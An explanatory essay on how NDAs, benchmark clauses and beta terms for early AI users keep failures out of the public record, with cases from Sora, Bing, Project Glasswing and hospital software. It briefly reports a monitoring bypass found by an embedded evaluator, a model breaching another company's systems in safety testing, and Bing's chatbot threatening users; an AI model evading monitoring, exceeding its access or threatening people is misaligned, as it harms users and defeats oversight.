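# Confidentiality terms for early AI users and the loss of evidence about failures

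## How confidentiality terms keep failures out of public knowledge

Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) systems commonly let some people use or test a system before its public release. In return, they often ask these early users to agree to confidentiality terms, which are contract clauses that forbid them to disclose what the developer shows them. Early users may be the first people outside the company to see the system fail, whether by doing harm, malfunctioning, breaking a rule or performing worse than the developer claimed. If the terms stop them from reporting these failures, buyers, researchers and regulators judge the system on a record that leaves some of them out.

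Nobody knows how much evidence is lost this way, because suppressed reports leave little to count. The case therefore has to rest on the wording of contracts, the few episodes that became public, and more careful measurements of the same problem in other fields, such as studies of unpublished drug trials in medicine.

### What early users see

A beta tester tries an unfinished product on everyday tasks, usually without pay, and runs into the crashes, lost work and wrong answers that the developer hopes to fix before launch. A pilot customer is an organisation, such as a hospital or a bank, that runs the system on its own work for a trial period. It learns whether the tool did the job on real cases at a price worth paying, which the developer may not know. Red-teamers test a system by deliberately trying to make it fail or do harm, so the ones a developer hires see its worst behaviour and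 often learn exactly how to produce it.

Embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside an AI company with nearly the same access as its staff, get the closest look at failures and can find faults in safeguards that customers never touch. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes how METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, placed one person for three weeks at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. METR found that changing a single setting relabelled an AI agent's traffic, which made it bypass the company's monitoring entirely. A customer using Claude from outside could not have noticed this.

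### The terms

Most of these arrangements start from a *non-disclosure agreement* (NDA), a contract or clause that forbids a person to reveal information received from the other party. One example is the *Beta Tester Nondisclosure Agreement* from Lovable, a company whose AI tool builds apps from written descriptions. Testers accept it by clicking a button. It covers "any and all technical and non-technical information" that the company discloses. Testers may repeat what is already public. If a court or government body orders them to disclose more, they may do so after warning the company. The agreement has no *carve-out* (an exception that permits specified disclosures) for testers who want to warn other users or a regulator about a danger.

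Some narrower terms also restrict what customers can say. A *benchmark clause* forbids a customer to publish test results about a product without the vendor's consent, even if the tests were fair and used the customer's own data. A *non-disparagement clause* forbids negative statements about the company. It can cover true statements and information the speaker learned elsewhere, because it restricts statements based on how they make the company look.

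People who intend to publish a report face further conditions. An *embargo* bars them from speaking before a set date. *Prior review* requires them to show the developer the text before publication; by itself, it lets the developer point out errors and object, but not change the text. A *redaction right* lets the developer remove passages before publication. A *veto right* lets it stop publication altogether. Charnock and colleagues call the veto an "exit clause" and describe a version in which the public would still learn the purpose and dates of the assessment but none of its findings. People still disagree about which of these rights AI companies should hold over evaluators.

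### Trade secrets and enforcement

Companies usually justify these terms as protection for trade secrets. A trade secret is business information that gives its owner an advantage because competitors do not have it, such as the method for training a model. The law review note *Loosening the Confidentiality Straitjacket* (2026) sets out the traditional American test, which requires that the information be proprietary, that the business hold it in confidence, and that it not be general knowledge. Protection can last indefinitely, as long as the information stays secret. Because the business must hold the information in confidence, it wants signatures even from testers it trusts. If it shows an unreleased system to hundreds of strangers without asking them to keep it secret, it will struggle to argue later that it held anything in confidence.

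It is less clear whether a failure can be a trade secret. The fact that a chatbot recommended a dangerous drug dose hardly seems like proprietary know-how, but logs showing why a safety filter missed the recommendation come closer. *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (Reuters, 2026) cites an unnamed person with knowledge of past dealings with AI companies, who said that what the companies regard as crucial intellectual property can overlap with what an outsider needs to judge a model's risk.

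Under the prevailing common-law rule, the parties to a contract can make virtually any type of information confidential by agreeing that it is, according to *Loosening the Confidentiality Straitjacket*. A company that fails to convince a court that it had a trade secret may still win a claim for breach of contract.

A company's easiest way to penalise a tester is to end the agreement, which doesn't require a court. Either side can end the Lovable agreement on thirty days' notice, after which the tester must stop using the confidential material. The company does not have to allege a breach. Professional evaluators need access to earn a living, and Charnock and colleagues warn that depending on a developer for future work gives them a reason to soften their findings. Company staff have more to lose. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI cuts ties with three staff over sensitive information*, reported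 that OpenAI had let go two safety researchers and a programme manager who had allegedly shared sensitive details with an outside testing group. Because they were employees, the episode is only indirect evidence about what testers risk.

If the company sues, it can ask for *damages*, money to cover the loss that the disclosure caused, or for an *injunction*, a court order to stop disclosing. Courts generally expect a company to show harm that money could not repair before they grant an injunction. Lovable's testers agree in advance that a breach will cause the company irreparable damage and entitle it to an injunction, so they have less to argue in court.

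### Why vague wording is enough

Most testers who keep quiet about a failure probably do so long before anyone calls a lawyer. Suppose a Lovable tester discovers that the beta version shows one user's data to another. A lawyer could argue either way about whether this is confidential. The agreement's definition covers information that the company "disclosed", and the company didn't disclose this flaw to the tester. But the definition also covers whatever the tester "reasonably should have known" to be confidential, and bugs are a large part of what such agreements are for. *Beta Agreements From A to Z*, a guide by the contract software seller Ironclad, lists bugs next to unreleased features among the things testers may not share. How long the duty lasts under Lovable's agreement is also unclear on a quick reading, since one clause binds the tester "at all times", including after the agreement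 ends, and a later one ends the duty three years after termination.

A court might well side with the tester. An NDA must be reasonably limited in scope and tailored to a legitimate business interest, and a judge may be reluctant to punish someone for warning about leaks of personal data. However, *Loosening the Confidentiality Straitjacket* also describes judges who routinely enforce these agreements as written, and who scrutinise deals between businesses even less because they assume the parties bargained as equals. The note is about employees, but if its reading is right, a pilot customer would have a weaker case than a worker. The tester also can't get a court's answer without first speaking out, being sued and paying for a defence, an expense they can avoid by staying quiet.

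The best measurements of this effect also come from employment. California, New Jersey and Illinois passed laws that barred firms from using NDAs to conceal illegal conduct at work. Sockin, Sojourner and Starr, in *Nondisclosure agreements and externalities from silence*, studied how these laws affected reviews on Glassdoor, a website where workers rate their employers. The Upjohn Institute's *How broad non-disclosure agreements leave job seekers in the dark* (2026) gives the main figures. Average ratings fell by about 6%, with the drop concentrated among firms that already rated poorly. Mentions of harassment rose by 24%. Reviewers wrote about 8% more about drawbacks but no more about advantages. This last result matters most here because it means the NDAs had been holding back bad news in particular. Holstead, Huang and Pinto (2025), in *Employee Non-Disclosure Agreements and Corporate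 News*, similarly found that after state laws weakened NDAs about misconduct, the affected firms got more coverage in the business press, and its tone was more negative.

Neither group studied AI testers, who have different grievances and less at stake than people who depend on an employer for their wages. The new laws also took away some of the employers' legal power as well as clearing up doubt, so the figures do not distinguish speech that was already lawful from speech the laws newly allowed.

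Confidentiality terms can also encourage people to share information. Gius, in *Do NDAs Help to Sell Ideas?*, found that sellers on an online marketplace for digital startups were 24% more likely to share their profit figures if they required an NDA from bidders. An AI developer whose testers had not promised confidentiality might likewise show them less, or admit fewer of them. However, Gius, Kapacinskaite and Mare (2026), in *Markets for Acquisitions on Digital Platforms*, found that sellers who used NDAs got higher prices when they sold but were less likely to sell at all. If the same holds for testing, some of the outsiders a developer most wants will decline to sign.

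### Where a failure can end up

Some failures never become known outside the organisation where they happened. A pilot customer may find the tool useless, let the trial lapse and tell nobody, perhaps not even the developer, who then can't fix the problem.

In other cases the tester reports the failure through the channel the contract provides, and only the developer learns of it. Beta testing is meant to produce such reports, and they can work very well for getting flaws fixed. Anthropic took less than a day to fix one of the bugs that METR found, which had left some agent activity unmonitored. But rivals with the same flaw and customers choosing between products won't learn of the failure from a private report unless the developer chooses to disclose it. Developers sometimes do. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that Meta had become the third major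 AI company, after Anthropic and OpenAI, to disclose that one of its models had breached another company's systems during safety testing.

Failures can also become known late, when an embargo lifts, a contract expires or a lawsuit makes documents public. The delay is harmful in AI because developers replace their models so often. A tester who waits out Lovable's three-year confidentiality term will be describing a version that hardly anyone still uses, and the customers who needed the warning will already have bought it.

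In the remaining case, the public learns of a failure without seeing the evidence for it. People may hear, for example, that an evaluator found weaknesses in a company's monitoring, but have no access to the tests behind that verdict. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that a verdict alone is not enough while the science of AI risk is so immature. Readers should be able to form their own view of the hard judgement calls, and without the evidence they cannot tell a competent evaluator from an overly friendly one. Other developers also need the details to try the same safeguard on their own systems. Cotra accepts that some redaction is unavoidable, and mentions that a METR report on one incident included an appendix on methods but left out the evaluators' prompts and code.

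### Twenty pilots

An example with invented numbers shows how this affects the public record. Twenty organisations run pilots of the same AI product, and fourteen succeed while six fail. Half of the successes become public through press releases and conference talks, but only 5% of the failures do.

| | Pilots run | Chance of becoming public | Expected public reports | Expected silent pilots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
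| Succeeded | 14 | 50% | 7 | 7 |
| Failed | 6 | 5% | 0.3 | 5.7 |
| Total | 20 | | 7.3 | 12.7 |

The true failure rate is 6 out of 20, or 30%, but the public can expect to see only 0.3 failures in 7.3 reports, or about 4%. Each of the six failures has a 95% chance of staying hidden. The probability that all six stay hidden, leaving only success stories in the public record, is 0.95⁶, or about 74%.

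Public evidence is distorted because failures become public 5% of the time and successes 50% of the time. The ratio of failures to successes is 6 to 14 in the pilots, but only a tenth of that in public. If successes had also become public only 5% of the time, outsiders would have had very little to read, but it would have given a fair picture on average.

Lovable's contract with its testers can create such a gap. Testers may not disclose confidential information, but they grant the company a perpetual right to use their names, quotes and screenshots in its marketing without asking again, so it can publish the favorable comments. This contract doesn't show how large the gap is across the industry, and the tenfold difference here is an assumption. The Glassdoor changes were far smaller, though they reflect the effect of narrowing one kind of NDA rather than removing every restraint.

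Of the 12.7 pilots that nobody hears about, 5.7 failed, or about 45%, so an unreported pilot is about one and a half times as likely to have failed as an average one. An outsider can use this only if they know that the unreported pilots exist. They lack the *denominator*, the total number of trials, pilots or tests run, which is needed to turn a count of known failures into a failure rate. A better product that succeeded in all fourteen of its pilots, half of which became public, would also leave seven success stories and no failures, so an outsider could not tell the two products apart.

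If the outsider knows there were twenty pilots, seven public successes leave thirteen pilots unaccounted for, and the failure rate could be anything up to 65%. If the outsider also knows that about half of successes become public, seven reports imply about fourteen successes and therefore about six failures, which is the correct number. The total number of pilots would reveal little about how the product works, but an NDA can cover even that. Lovable's definition of confidential information, for example, includes the existence of any agreement between the company and the tester.

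As confidentiality terms become more common, outsiders can conclude less from hearing nothing bad. *Non Disclosure Agreement and the Market for Talent* makes this argument about employers. An absence of complaints is mildly good news about a workplace when few firms bind their staff to confidentiality, but a job seeker can learn almost nothing from it once most firms do. A hospital comparing AI vendors would be in much the same position.

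### Silence that no contract caused

The example holds regardless of why only 5% of failures become public. Contracts may explain most of this low share or very little of it. If lifting every confidentiality term only doubled the share to 10%, the apparent failure rate would rise from 4% to about 8%, still far below 30%.

Customers have their own reasons to keep quiet. A failed pilot embarrasses the manager who argued for it, and disclosing it can expose weaknesses in the customer's systems. The second worry came up in Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic gave an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, to launch partners such as Apple and Microsoft and to more than 40 other organisations for defensive security work. The findings at issue were mostly flaws that the model had helped to find in ordinary software, rather than failures of the AI, but the confidentiality problem was the same.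 Josh Gottheimer, a US congressman, had written to Anthropic to complain, and his office blamed NDAs for preventing participants from sharing information about critical vulnerabilities (*Gottheimer Praises Anthropic for Taking Action After Addressing His Concerns*, 2026). Anthropic replied that there was "never a specific Glasswing NDA" and that the partners had asked for the protections in their agreements, as teiss reported in *Anthropic to let partners share Mythos cybersecurity findings with others*. According to Quartz (2026), the company said the partners feared exposing sensitive findings and becoming targets for attackers.

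The contracts restrained the partners, and at least some of the partners had wanted the restraint. In May 2026 Anthropic began telling partners that they could generally share findings at their own discretion. Gizmodo, in *Anthropic Is Loosening the Secrecy Around Claude Mythos*, pointed out that the chief security officer of Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, published an account of its work with the model about a week later. The timing suggests that the terms had kept some information from being published, but one blog post is weak evidence, and Cloudflare might have published around then anyway.

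Fear of lawsuits discourages both customers and developers from disclosing failures. If a hospital admits that an AI tool contributed to an injury, the patient's lawyer can use the admission against the hospital, even if the vendor's contract allows the disclosure. Charnock and colleagues note that developers are reluctant to share incident reports and board minutes with evaluators because doing so may expose the documents to compelled disclosure.

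Testers may also have nowhere useful to report a failure. A beta tester with a worrying result can use the developer's feedback form or social media, but may reasonably think neither will do much good. Professionals can have a similar problem. Charnock and colleagues observe that METR's public report on its pilot at Anthropic describes no formal route for taking a concern higher if the company had declined to fix what METR found. Writing up a failed trial also takes days of work, which is usually unpaid.

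When the record contains only a restrictive clause and an absence of complaints, the clause may have caused the silence, but embarrassment or fear of a lawsuit may explain it just as well. The Glassdoor research is more persuasive because reviews changed when the law did, in the expected direction and most of all in industries where NDAs were common. Testimony from someone who wanted to speak but held back because of the contract would also be strong evidence.

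## Beta and early-access programmes

Beta terms range from no secrecy clause to a lifelong ban on discussing the product. Among the large AI developers, the mildest terms are for betas that any customer can join. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) cover alpha, preview, early-access and beta services in a short section that disclaims all warranties but doesn't require testers to keep anything secret. The beta section of Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* also has no confidentiality clause, and it caps Anthropic's liability at $1,000 or less.

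A company's general confidentiality clause can still apply to a beta. The clause in an older version of OpenAI's *Business Terms* covers anything OpenAI discloses that a customer should reasonably understand to be confidential. An unannounced feature would probably qualify, but a wrong answer is less likely to, because the customer owns the model's output under the same terms.

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, takes the opposite approach. AWS (2026) claims ownership of testers' "observations or information regarding the performance, features, and functionality" of a beta. Testers may use these observations only for internal evaluation and must treat them as Amazon's confidential information. The same confidentiality applies to anything else about the beta, including its existence. Unlike Lovable's definition, these terms clearly cover flaws that testers find themselves.

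Google Cloud's *Additional Terms for Generative AI Preview Products* bar customers from showing a preview's output to a third party without Google's written permission. A tester could apparently write that a model gave dangerous medical advice but couldn't publish the answer, so readers would have to trust the tester's account. The ban has wide exemptions, however. On Google's main platform for business AI, it doesn't apply to several flagship models, such as Gemini 3.1 Pro, or to any preview that customers pay for. Google also runs a test programme that users must apply to join, and its Google Cloud terms protect whatever either side would normally regard as confidential. That includes user feedback, though the clause seems meant partly to limit what Google does with the feedback.

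On Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, a customer's use of an "Early Access Preview" is confidential under the customer's NDA with Microsoft or, if there is none, under its services agreement. This category includes features labelled frontier, private preview or experimental. Ordinary previews of generative AI features have no confidentiality clause of their own.

The beta terms of two smaller software companies differ widely, although neither contract is specific to AI. Jotform, which sells online forms, forbids testers from ever telling anyone about their "experience with or opinions about the Product". Testers also accept that the product may not yet comply with the law, and their promise of confidentiality would cover any violation they noticed. Airship (2025), whose beta terms are for business customers, requires confidentiality about non-public features and information only until they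 become generally available.

| Terms | What is confidential | Are bugs and performance covered? | When the duty ends | Exception for safety warnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS betas | Test observations and anything else about the beta | Yes, explicitly | Five years after the customer's whole agreement ends | None |
| Google Cloud generative AI previews | Output, with many models exempt | Output yes, descriptions apparently not | Not stated | None |
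| Google Cloud test programme | What either side would normally treat as confidential, including feedback | Probably | Main customer agreement governs after release | None |
| Microsoft early access previews | The customer's use of the preview | Probably | Depends on the customer's NDA or services agreement | None in the preview terms |
| OpenAI beta services | Nothing specific to betas | Only if a general clause applies | No end date in the older general clause | Only disclosures that the law requires |
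| Anthropic beta services | Nothing specific to betas | Only if another clause applies | Not stated | None in the beta section |
| Lovable beta | Nearly all information the company discloses | Unclear | Three years after termination | Only court or government orders |
| Jotform beta | Participation, experience and opinions | Yes, explicitly | Never | None |
| Airship betas | Non-public features and information, and participation | Probably | When the information becomes generally available | None in the beta terms |

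None of these terms has an exception for a tester who volunteers a warning about a danger. The exceptions for court orders and legal duties help only after somebody else has learned enough to ask for the information. The NDAs that customers sign might contain a better exception, but they aren't public.

### When the duty ends

The stated length of a confidentiality period can be misleading because it also matters when the period starts. AWS (2026) binds customers for five years after their agreement with Amazon ends, as well as during it, and that agreement covers the entire account rather than just the beta. A company that tests a beta in 2026 and remains an Amazon customer until 2036 would have to keep its unpublished findings secret until 2041.

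Lovable's terms have a similar problem. A tester who stops logging in hasn't terminated the agreement, so the three-year period never begins unless one side gives notice.

Microsoft sets a fixed confidentiality period for private previews of its server operating systems, which aren't AI products. Testers must keep confidential information to themselves for five years from the day they start using the preview or the day of its commercial release, whichever is first. They can at least work out when the period ends, but the product may have been on sale for years by then.

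Airship's approach looks the most generous because its duty of confidentiality ends once the information becomes public, but that may not happen when the product launches. If Airship fixes a serious bug a week before release, the public gets the repaired feature and never hears about the bug, and on a strict reading the tester still can't mention it. The same applies to a product that the company abandons because it failed in testing, which is the kind of result outsiders would most like to know about.

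Google Cloud's beta agreement ends automatically for a product that reaches general release, and the customer's main agreement takes over. But the beta agreement lists confidentiality among the clauses that survive termination, in a passage mainly about either side ending the agreement by notice. A tester would need a lawyer to know whether they can discuss what they saw during testing once the product has launched.

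### The Sora protest

Early access can also give a developer control over what testers show to the public. In 2024 OpenAI gave hundreds of artists access to Sora, its unreleased model for generating video. On 26 November some of them posted a tool on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, that let anyone use their access to make videos. In an open letter posted with it, they complained that artists were doing unpaid testing and publicity for a company valued at $150 billion. They also objected that OpenAI had to approve every output before they could share it.

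OpenAI suspended access for all the artists after about three hours. The company responded that taking part was voluntary and nobody had to provide feedback. It expected testers to use Sora responsibly and not to share confidential details during development. OpenAI released Sora to paying subscribers on 9 December.

The protest did not reveal a hidden defect, and the artists said they weren't against using AI in art. Their complaint about approval matters here because a video generator's failures are mostly clips that nobody chooses to show. If the developer must also approve each clip, the published ones will make the model look better than it is, even if they are all genuine. One of the makers of *Air Head*, an early film made with Sora, told the trade site fxguide in April 2024 that the team had generated perhaps 300 times as much footage as it used. Viewers could not have known this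 from the film alone. His interview also suggests that OpenAI's programme did not prevent all discussion of the model's weaknesses.

### The early Bing reports

On 23 November 2022, an early user of Microsoft's Bing chatbot reported a failure in public, with no visible effect. The user posted on Microsoft's public support forum that the chatbot, which called itself Sidney, was misbehaving, and included some of its hostile replies. When the user threatened to report it, the bot replied that this was useless because nobody would listen.

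Microsoft launched its new Bing chatbot on 7 February 2023. Within days, users were publishing conversations in which it insulted or threatened them, and a *New York Times* columnist described one in which it said it loved him and urged him to leave his wife. On 17 February, Microsoft limited conversations to five turns because the worst behaviour seemed to occur in long ones. Commentators then found the November post, which had been public for about eleven weeks before the launch.

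It isn't clear why the warning had so little effect. The people who ran the chatbot may never have seen a post on a general support forum, or they may have seen it and thought they had fixed the problem. Microsoft said at the time that Sydney was an old codename for a chat feature it had been testing in India since 2020. It said the feature was based on earlier models and that the tests had informed the new product. In 2024 it acknowledged that some tests in India had included an early version of GPT-4, the OpenAI model behind the new Bing. It isn't known whether this user had been talking to that version.

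Removing confidentiality terms would not by itself have prevented the bad launch, because somebody also has to receive the report, recognise that it matters and have the power to delay a release. But the post later let outsiders establish that similar behaviour had appeared well before the launch, which they could hardly have done if the tester had been under terms like Amazon's.

### Do early failures mislead?

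Developers have a reasonable argument for keeping beta failures quiet. An unfinished product has faults that its makers already know about and intend to fix, and widely shared reports of those faults can put people off the finished product even after they are fixed. Fear of such reports could also make a company test later, or with fewer people. Microsoft warns in its terms that preview models may be more likely to produce harmful content and easier to *jailbreak* (trick into ignoring their safety rules). AWS warns in its terms that a beta may differ from the version it releases.

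This argument justifies secrecy up to release, and perhaps for a few weeks more while the new version replaces the old one. It doesn't justify Amazon's five years after the account closes, or Jotform's permanent ban. Once a product is on sale, its maker can answer an old complaint by pointing to the current version, and readers can test the claim themselves. A longer duty needs another reason, such as protecting a design that competitors could copy. That may be a good reason, but it doesn't cover a tester's opinion of how well the product worked.

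If early impressions are unreliable, early praise should be as misleading as early criticism. Yet Lovable can use testers' favourable comments in its advertising, and Jotform can quote feedback publicly if it omits the tester's name. Airship is more even-handed in one respect, since it needs a customer's written consent to use a quotation, and customers can join the beta without giving it.

OpenAI and Anthropic offer ordinary betas without special confidentiality terms, and Google lets customers share the output of its best-known preview models. These companies evidently don't think that open criticism of a preview would ruin the eventual product. Their choice is weaker evidence that private tests can do without confidentiality, because the developer may not have announced the product yet. Labelling reports with the version and date would address much of the concern that they mislead readers,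 though people who repeat a striking failure on social media often leave out such details.

The Bing case also suggests that early failures can persist. Users met the same kind of hostility in February as in November, though the November chatbot may have run on a different model.

### Models that only selected users can try

Confidentiality in ordinary betas matters less if the public gets the product soon afterwards, because thousands of new users will find many of the same faults. In 2026, some of the strongest models had no such release. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations through Project Glasswing. At the end of September, Google announced Gemini 4 Argon but withheld it from the public for the time being, as Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported.

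The first users of Gemini 4 Argon were a small group of testers working on cyber defence, according to *Google pulls back the curtain to tease Gemini 4 Argon* (Schenck, 2026). Google planned to extend access to paying customers later but had not confirmed a general launch date, according to *Google Begins Phased Rollout Of Gemini 4 Argon, Starting With Cyber Defenders* (Kanchwala, 2026). During a phased release like this, the selected users and any testers the company has hired may be the only outsiders who know how the model behaves in real work.

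It is hard to establish what these users may say. Google's published cloud terms are only a default, and Google could have written a separate agreement for them. Google lists the models whose output customers may share, but the July 2026 version of the list predates Argon and doesn't include it. If Google supplied Argon to the defenders as a free preview under the default terms, they could not show its output to anyone without written permission. If they paid for it, the ban might not apply.

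Anthropic says its trusted-access programmes may have extra terms, which it presents to applicants before they get access, so its public terms alone don't establish what participants may disclose. The Glasswing partners, for instance, could not generally share findings at their own discretion until Anthropic loosened their terms. On Azure, Microsoft's confidentiality rule for early access would normally cover any model the company labels "frontier" or "private preview".

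Some of this secrecy is justified. A defender who finds a flaw in a hospital's software should give the hospital time to repair it before making it public, and instructions for getting an AI model to attack a network are dangerous. But reports that the model missed obvious flaws, invented others or went beyond its instructions would give an attacker little help, and terms that make every observation confidential prohibit such reports too.

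Confidentiality is also easier to enforce in a small group. If forty organisations have a model and one anonymously describes a failure, the developer can probably narrow down who it was. A confidentiality duty that lasts until general availability, like Airship's, could last indefinitely if the model is never generally released.

### The Consumer Review Fairness Act

In the United States, some of these restrictions may be void. Congress passed the Consumer Review Fairness Act in 2016, after businesses used small print to threaten or charge customers who wrote bad reviews. The Act bars standard contracts from forbidding or penalising an individual's reviews, performance assessments and similar analyses of a company's goods, services or conduct, whether written, spoken or in pictures. It also bars them from transferring the intellectual property in a review to the company, although the company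 may ask for a non-exclusive licence to use it.

The Act protects individuals who had no real chance to negotiate a standard contract that a business uses "in the course of selling or leasing" its goods or services. It excludes contracts with employees and independent contractors, so it probably doesn't protect most paid testers. The Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general can take action against companies that use forbidden clauses. If a company sues a tester, the tester can also argue that the clause was void from the start.

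The Act leaves in place any duty of confidentiality that the law itself imposes, and it does not stop a company from suing for defamation. A contract may still forbid the disclosure of trade secrets or of confidential commercial information obtained from the company. A developer would say that everything about an unreleased product falls under this last exception. That is plausible for a launch date or an unannounced feature, but less so for a tester's opinion, which the tester did not get from the company.

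Jotform's testers take part on their own behalf and accept standard terms that expressly forbid them to share opinions of the product. Because access is free, Jotform could argue that it was not selling anything. A tester could reply that the company runs betas as part of its business of selling software. It is uncertain which argument a court would accept.

An individual who reviews a preview feature included in a paid AI subscription has a better case, because there is a sale. So does an individual developer with a paid AWS account. Amazon's ban on publishing test observations looks open to challenge in the developer's case, and so does its claim to own those observations, because the Act permits at most a non-exclusive licence. Amazon would probably answer that a beta's performance is confidential commercial information.

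Most customers who could give a thorough account of an AI system's failures are organisations, and the Act doesn't protect them. A hospital that accepts the same standard terms as an individual developer, with as little chance to negotiate them, has to rely on other law.

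## Business contracts and the ban on silencing hospitals

A business that buys software for everyday work often uses it for years and sees how it performs on thousands of real cases, so it learns things that a beta tester can't. Its results would be more useful to other buyers than a tester's first impressions, but software vendors have long used contracts to control whether the business may publish them.

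### The DeWitt clause

The benchmark clause comes from the database industry. In 1982 David DeWitt, then an assistant professor at the University of Wisconsin, developed a set of standard tests with Dina Bitton and Carolyn Turbyfill, ran them on several databases and published the results. Oracle's database was very slow. DeWitt later told the trade magazine eWeek that Larry Ellison, the head of Oracle, reacted by calling the chair of DeWitt's department. *That time Oracle tried to have a professor fired for benchmarking* reports only as hearsay that Ellison wanted DeWitt fired.

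Oracle then forbade anyone to publish benchmarks of its databases, and over time most other database vendors adopted the same term, according to Databricks (2021), which sells data and AI software. Moran (2003), in *The Devil's in the DeWitt Clause*, named Microsoft and Sybase among them. Microsoft's licence for its SQL Server database required customers to get "prior written approval" before disclosing any benchmark results to a third party. Customers agreed to this by installing the program. *The DeWitt Clause*, a post on a database consultant's website, explains which folder holds the licence text.

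Published comparisons often don't name the competing databases, and Databricks blames the clause for this. Readers learn that some product is slow, but not whether it is the one they are about to buy.

Vendors answer that benchmarks are hard to run and that outsiders get them wrong. Small Datum (2021), a blog about database performance, accepts both points but says they sound like bad faith from companies that haven't always sought the truth in their own benchmarks. Dicken, writing for the cloud database company PlanetScale in *Transparency in benchmarking*, concedes that no benchmark can tell customers exactly how a database will perform for them, because the result depends on the workload, storage, configuration and much else. Dicken still thinks that fair tests help customers compare products.

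An approval requirement doesn't select for accuracy, because a vendor has little reason to approve a careful test that its product lost or to block a careless one that it won. Approved results will therefore make the product look better than it is, for the same reason that the public record did in the example of the twenty pilots.

### The Network Associates case

Network Associates, which made McAfee antivirus software, used a licence that barred customers from publishing product reviews or benchmark tests without its permission. In 1999 a magazine ran an unfavourable review of its firewall, a program that blocks unwanted network traffic, and the company accused the magazine of breaking the licence, the legal news service Out-Law reported. The New York Attorney General's office investigated and sued the company over the clause in 2002.

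Kent Roberts, the company's general counsel, told eWeek that the company had seen reviewers test old versions of its products and wanted to make sure it was in touch with them. FindLaw's *N.Y. Case Calls Software License Speech Restrictions Into Question* (2003) sets out the vendors' fuller argument that reviewers who have to ask for consent will get the latest version and its documentation, and can then write a more accurate review. This is a reasonable argument for making reviewers notify the vendor, but it doesn't explain why the vendor should be able to refuse consent.

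In January 2003 a New York judge, Marilyn Shafer, permanently banned the company from using the wording. Bowman (2003), in *Court: Network Associates can't gag users*, reported that Shafer called the restriction deceptive because it falsely implied that customers who published reviews would be breaking the law. The court also relied on the fact that the restriction appeared on the software disks and the company's website, in a notice separate from the licence agreement, according to Law Journal Newsletters' *e-Commerce DOCKET SHEET* (2003).

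That detail makes the ruling much less useful to other customers. A vendor can avoid at least this objection by writing the same ban into the licence, and a New York trial court's decision doesn't bind courts elsewhere. Microsoft kept its clause, which Moran quoted in April 2003, three months after the ruling, and which was still in the licence for SQL Server 2017.

### Bans, conditions and reciprocal terms

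Some vendors have since replaced the ban with a condition. In 2021 Databricks published an excellent result for its own product on a large standard test and a much weaker one for its rival Snowflake. It then replaced its benchmark clause with what it called a "DeWitt Embrace" clause, which lets anyone publish results for Databricks as long as Databricks may publish results for their products. AWS had a similar term by January 2020. Small Datum's *Copyleft vs the DeWitt Clause* (2020) quotes the term, under which customers agree that Amazon may test their products and disclose the results "irrespective of any restrictions on Benchmarks" in their own terms.

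Small Datum compares these reciprocal terms to copyleft, the licensing rule that people who build on free software must share their own version on the same conditions. A database company that tests Amazon's product gives up the right to use its own clause to stop Amazon from testing back. Hospitals and banks, the customers whose experience matters most here, give up almost nothing because they have no software product to protect, so for them a reciprocal term is close to permission.

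Some other vendors have no such clause. Small Datum checked the terms of four newer database products, including MongoDB Atlas and CockroachDB, between 2019 and 2021 and found none of these clauses. PlanetScale has removed its clause. But Dicken says that many cloud vendors still restrict comparative tests.

Amazon and Microsoft also sell access to AI models. Because cloud companies attach different terms to different products and revise them often, a customer can't assume that a database term covers those models or that it doesn't. Outsiders regularly publish comparisons of the leading AI models by name, so benchmark clauses evidently don't keep those models' general test scores secret. Results from a customer's own work are much scarcer. For example, a hospital may know how often a model misreads its referral letters, which no public test measures.

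### What a general clause can cover

A business customer can have trouble publishing benchmark results even if its contract never mentions them. A general confidentiality clause, like the one in OpenAI's older business terms, can restrict publication even though the customer owns the model's output.

Suppose an insurer uses a model under terms like these to summarise claims, and after an update the summaries begin to leave out earlier injuries. The insurer owns the faulty summaries and can probably publish them once it has removed the personal details. When it complains, the vendor's engineers explain which change caused the fault and which other tasks it is likely to affect. That explanation is probably confidential because the vendor gave it in private. The insurer can warn others that the model fails at this task, but can't tell them why or which other tasks are likely to be affected.

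A cautious company might not publish even the summaries. Its lawyers would have to separate what the company observed from what the vendor told it, and most emails about a fault mix the two. If the lawyers get this wrong, the company faces a contract claim, while most of the benefit of publishing goes to other customers, some of whom may be competitors.

### Hospital records software

Hospitals had this problem with their computer systems long before generative AI. An *electronic health record* (EHR) system holds patients' notes and test results, and usually handles prescriptions and warns doctors about dangerous combinations of drugs. A badly designed screen can lead a doctor to order the wrong drug. One known error is picking "penicillamine" instead of "penicillin", which is next to it in the menu.

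The Institute of Medicine's *Health IT and Patient Safety* (2012) is the main study of how vendors' contracts affected knowledge of these failures. The institute, which advised the US government on health, had asked a committee to find out how such software affects patient safety. The committee concluded that the information it needed for an objective assessment was not available.

Its clearest example is a study by Nanji and colleagues of 3,850 computer-generated prescriptions, in which almost 12% had errors. The error rate varied from 5.1% with one prescribing system to 37.5% with another. A hospital choosing between the two would want to know which had the lower rate, but the researchers were not allowed to name the systems. They could only advise hospitals to choose their vendors carefully. The committee uses the example to argue that researchers should be allowed to identify products,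 but it does not specify who or what prevented them from doing so in this study.

The committee also had an example of how detailed information can help hospitals avoid each other's failures. A children's intensive care unit in Pittsburgh had more deaths after it introduced a computer system for doctors' orders. To avoid the same result, a similar unit in Seattle sent researchers to Pittsburgh to observe and talk to the staff. After months of correspondence, it worked out what had gone wrong there and avoided it. Several hospitals that studied the Pittsburgh case installed the same system with either no change in mortality or a fall of up to 20%. Because the product was the same, a simple warning to avoid it would have misled other hospitals. They needed to know how Pittsburgh had installed and used it, and few have the time to find this out by visiting.

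The committee found that software licences almost always contain nondisclosure clauses, which it thought might discourage users from sharing screenshots or describing unsafe features. Many contracts also had *hold-harmless clauses*, which shift liability away from the vendor. A hospital that believed it would bear all the blame for an unsafe feature had another reason to keep quiet about it.

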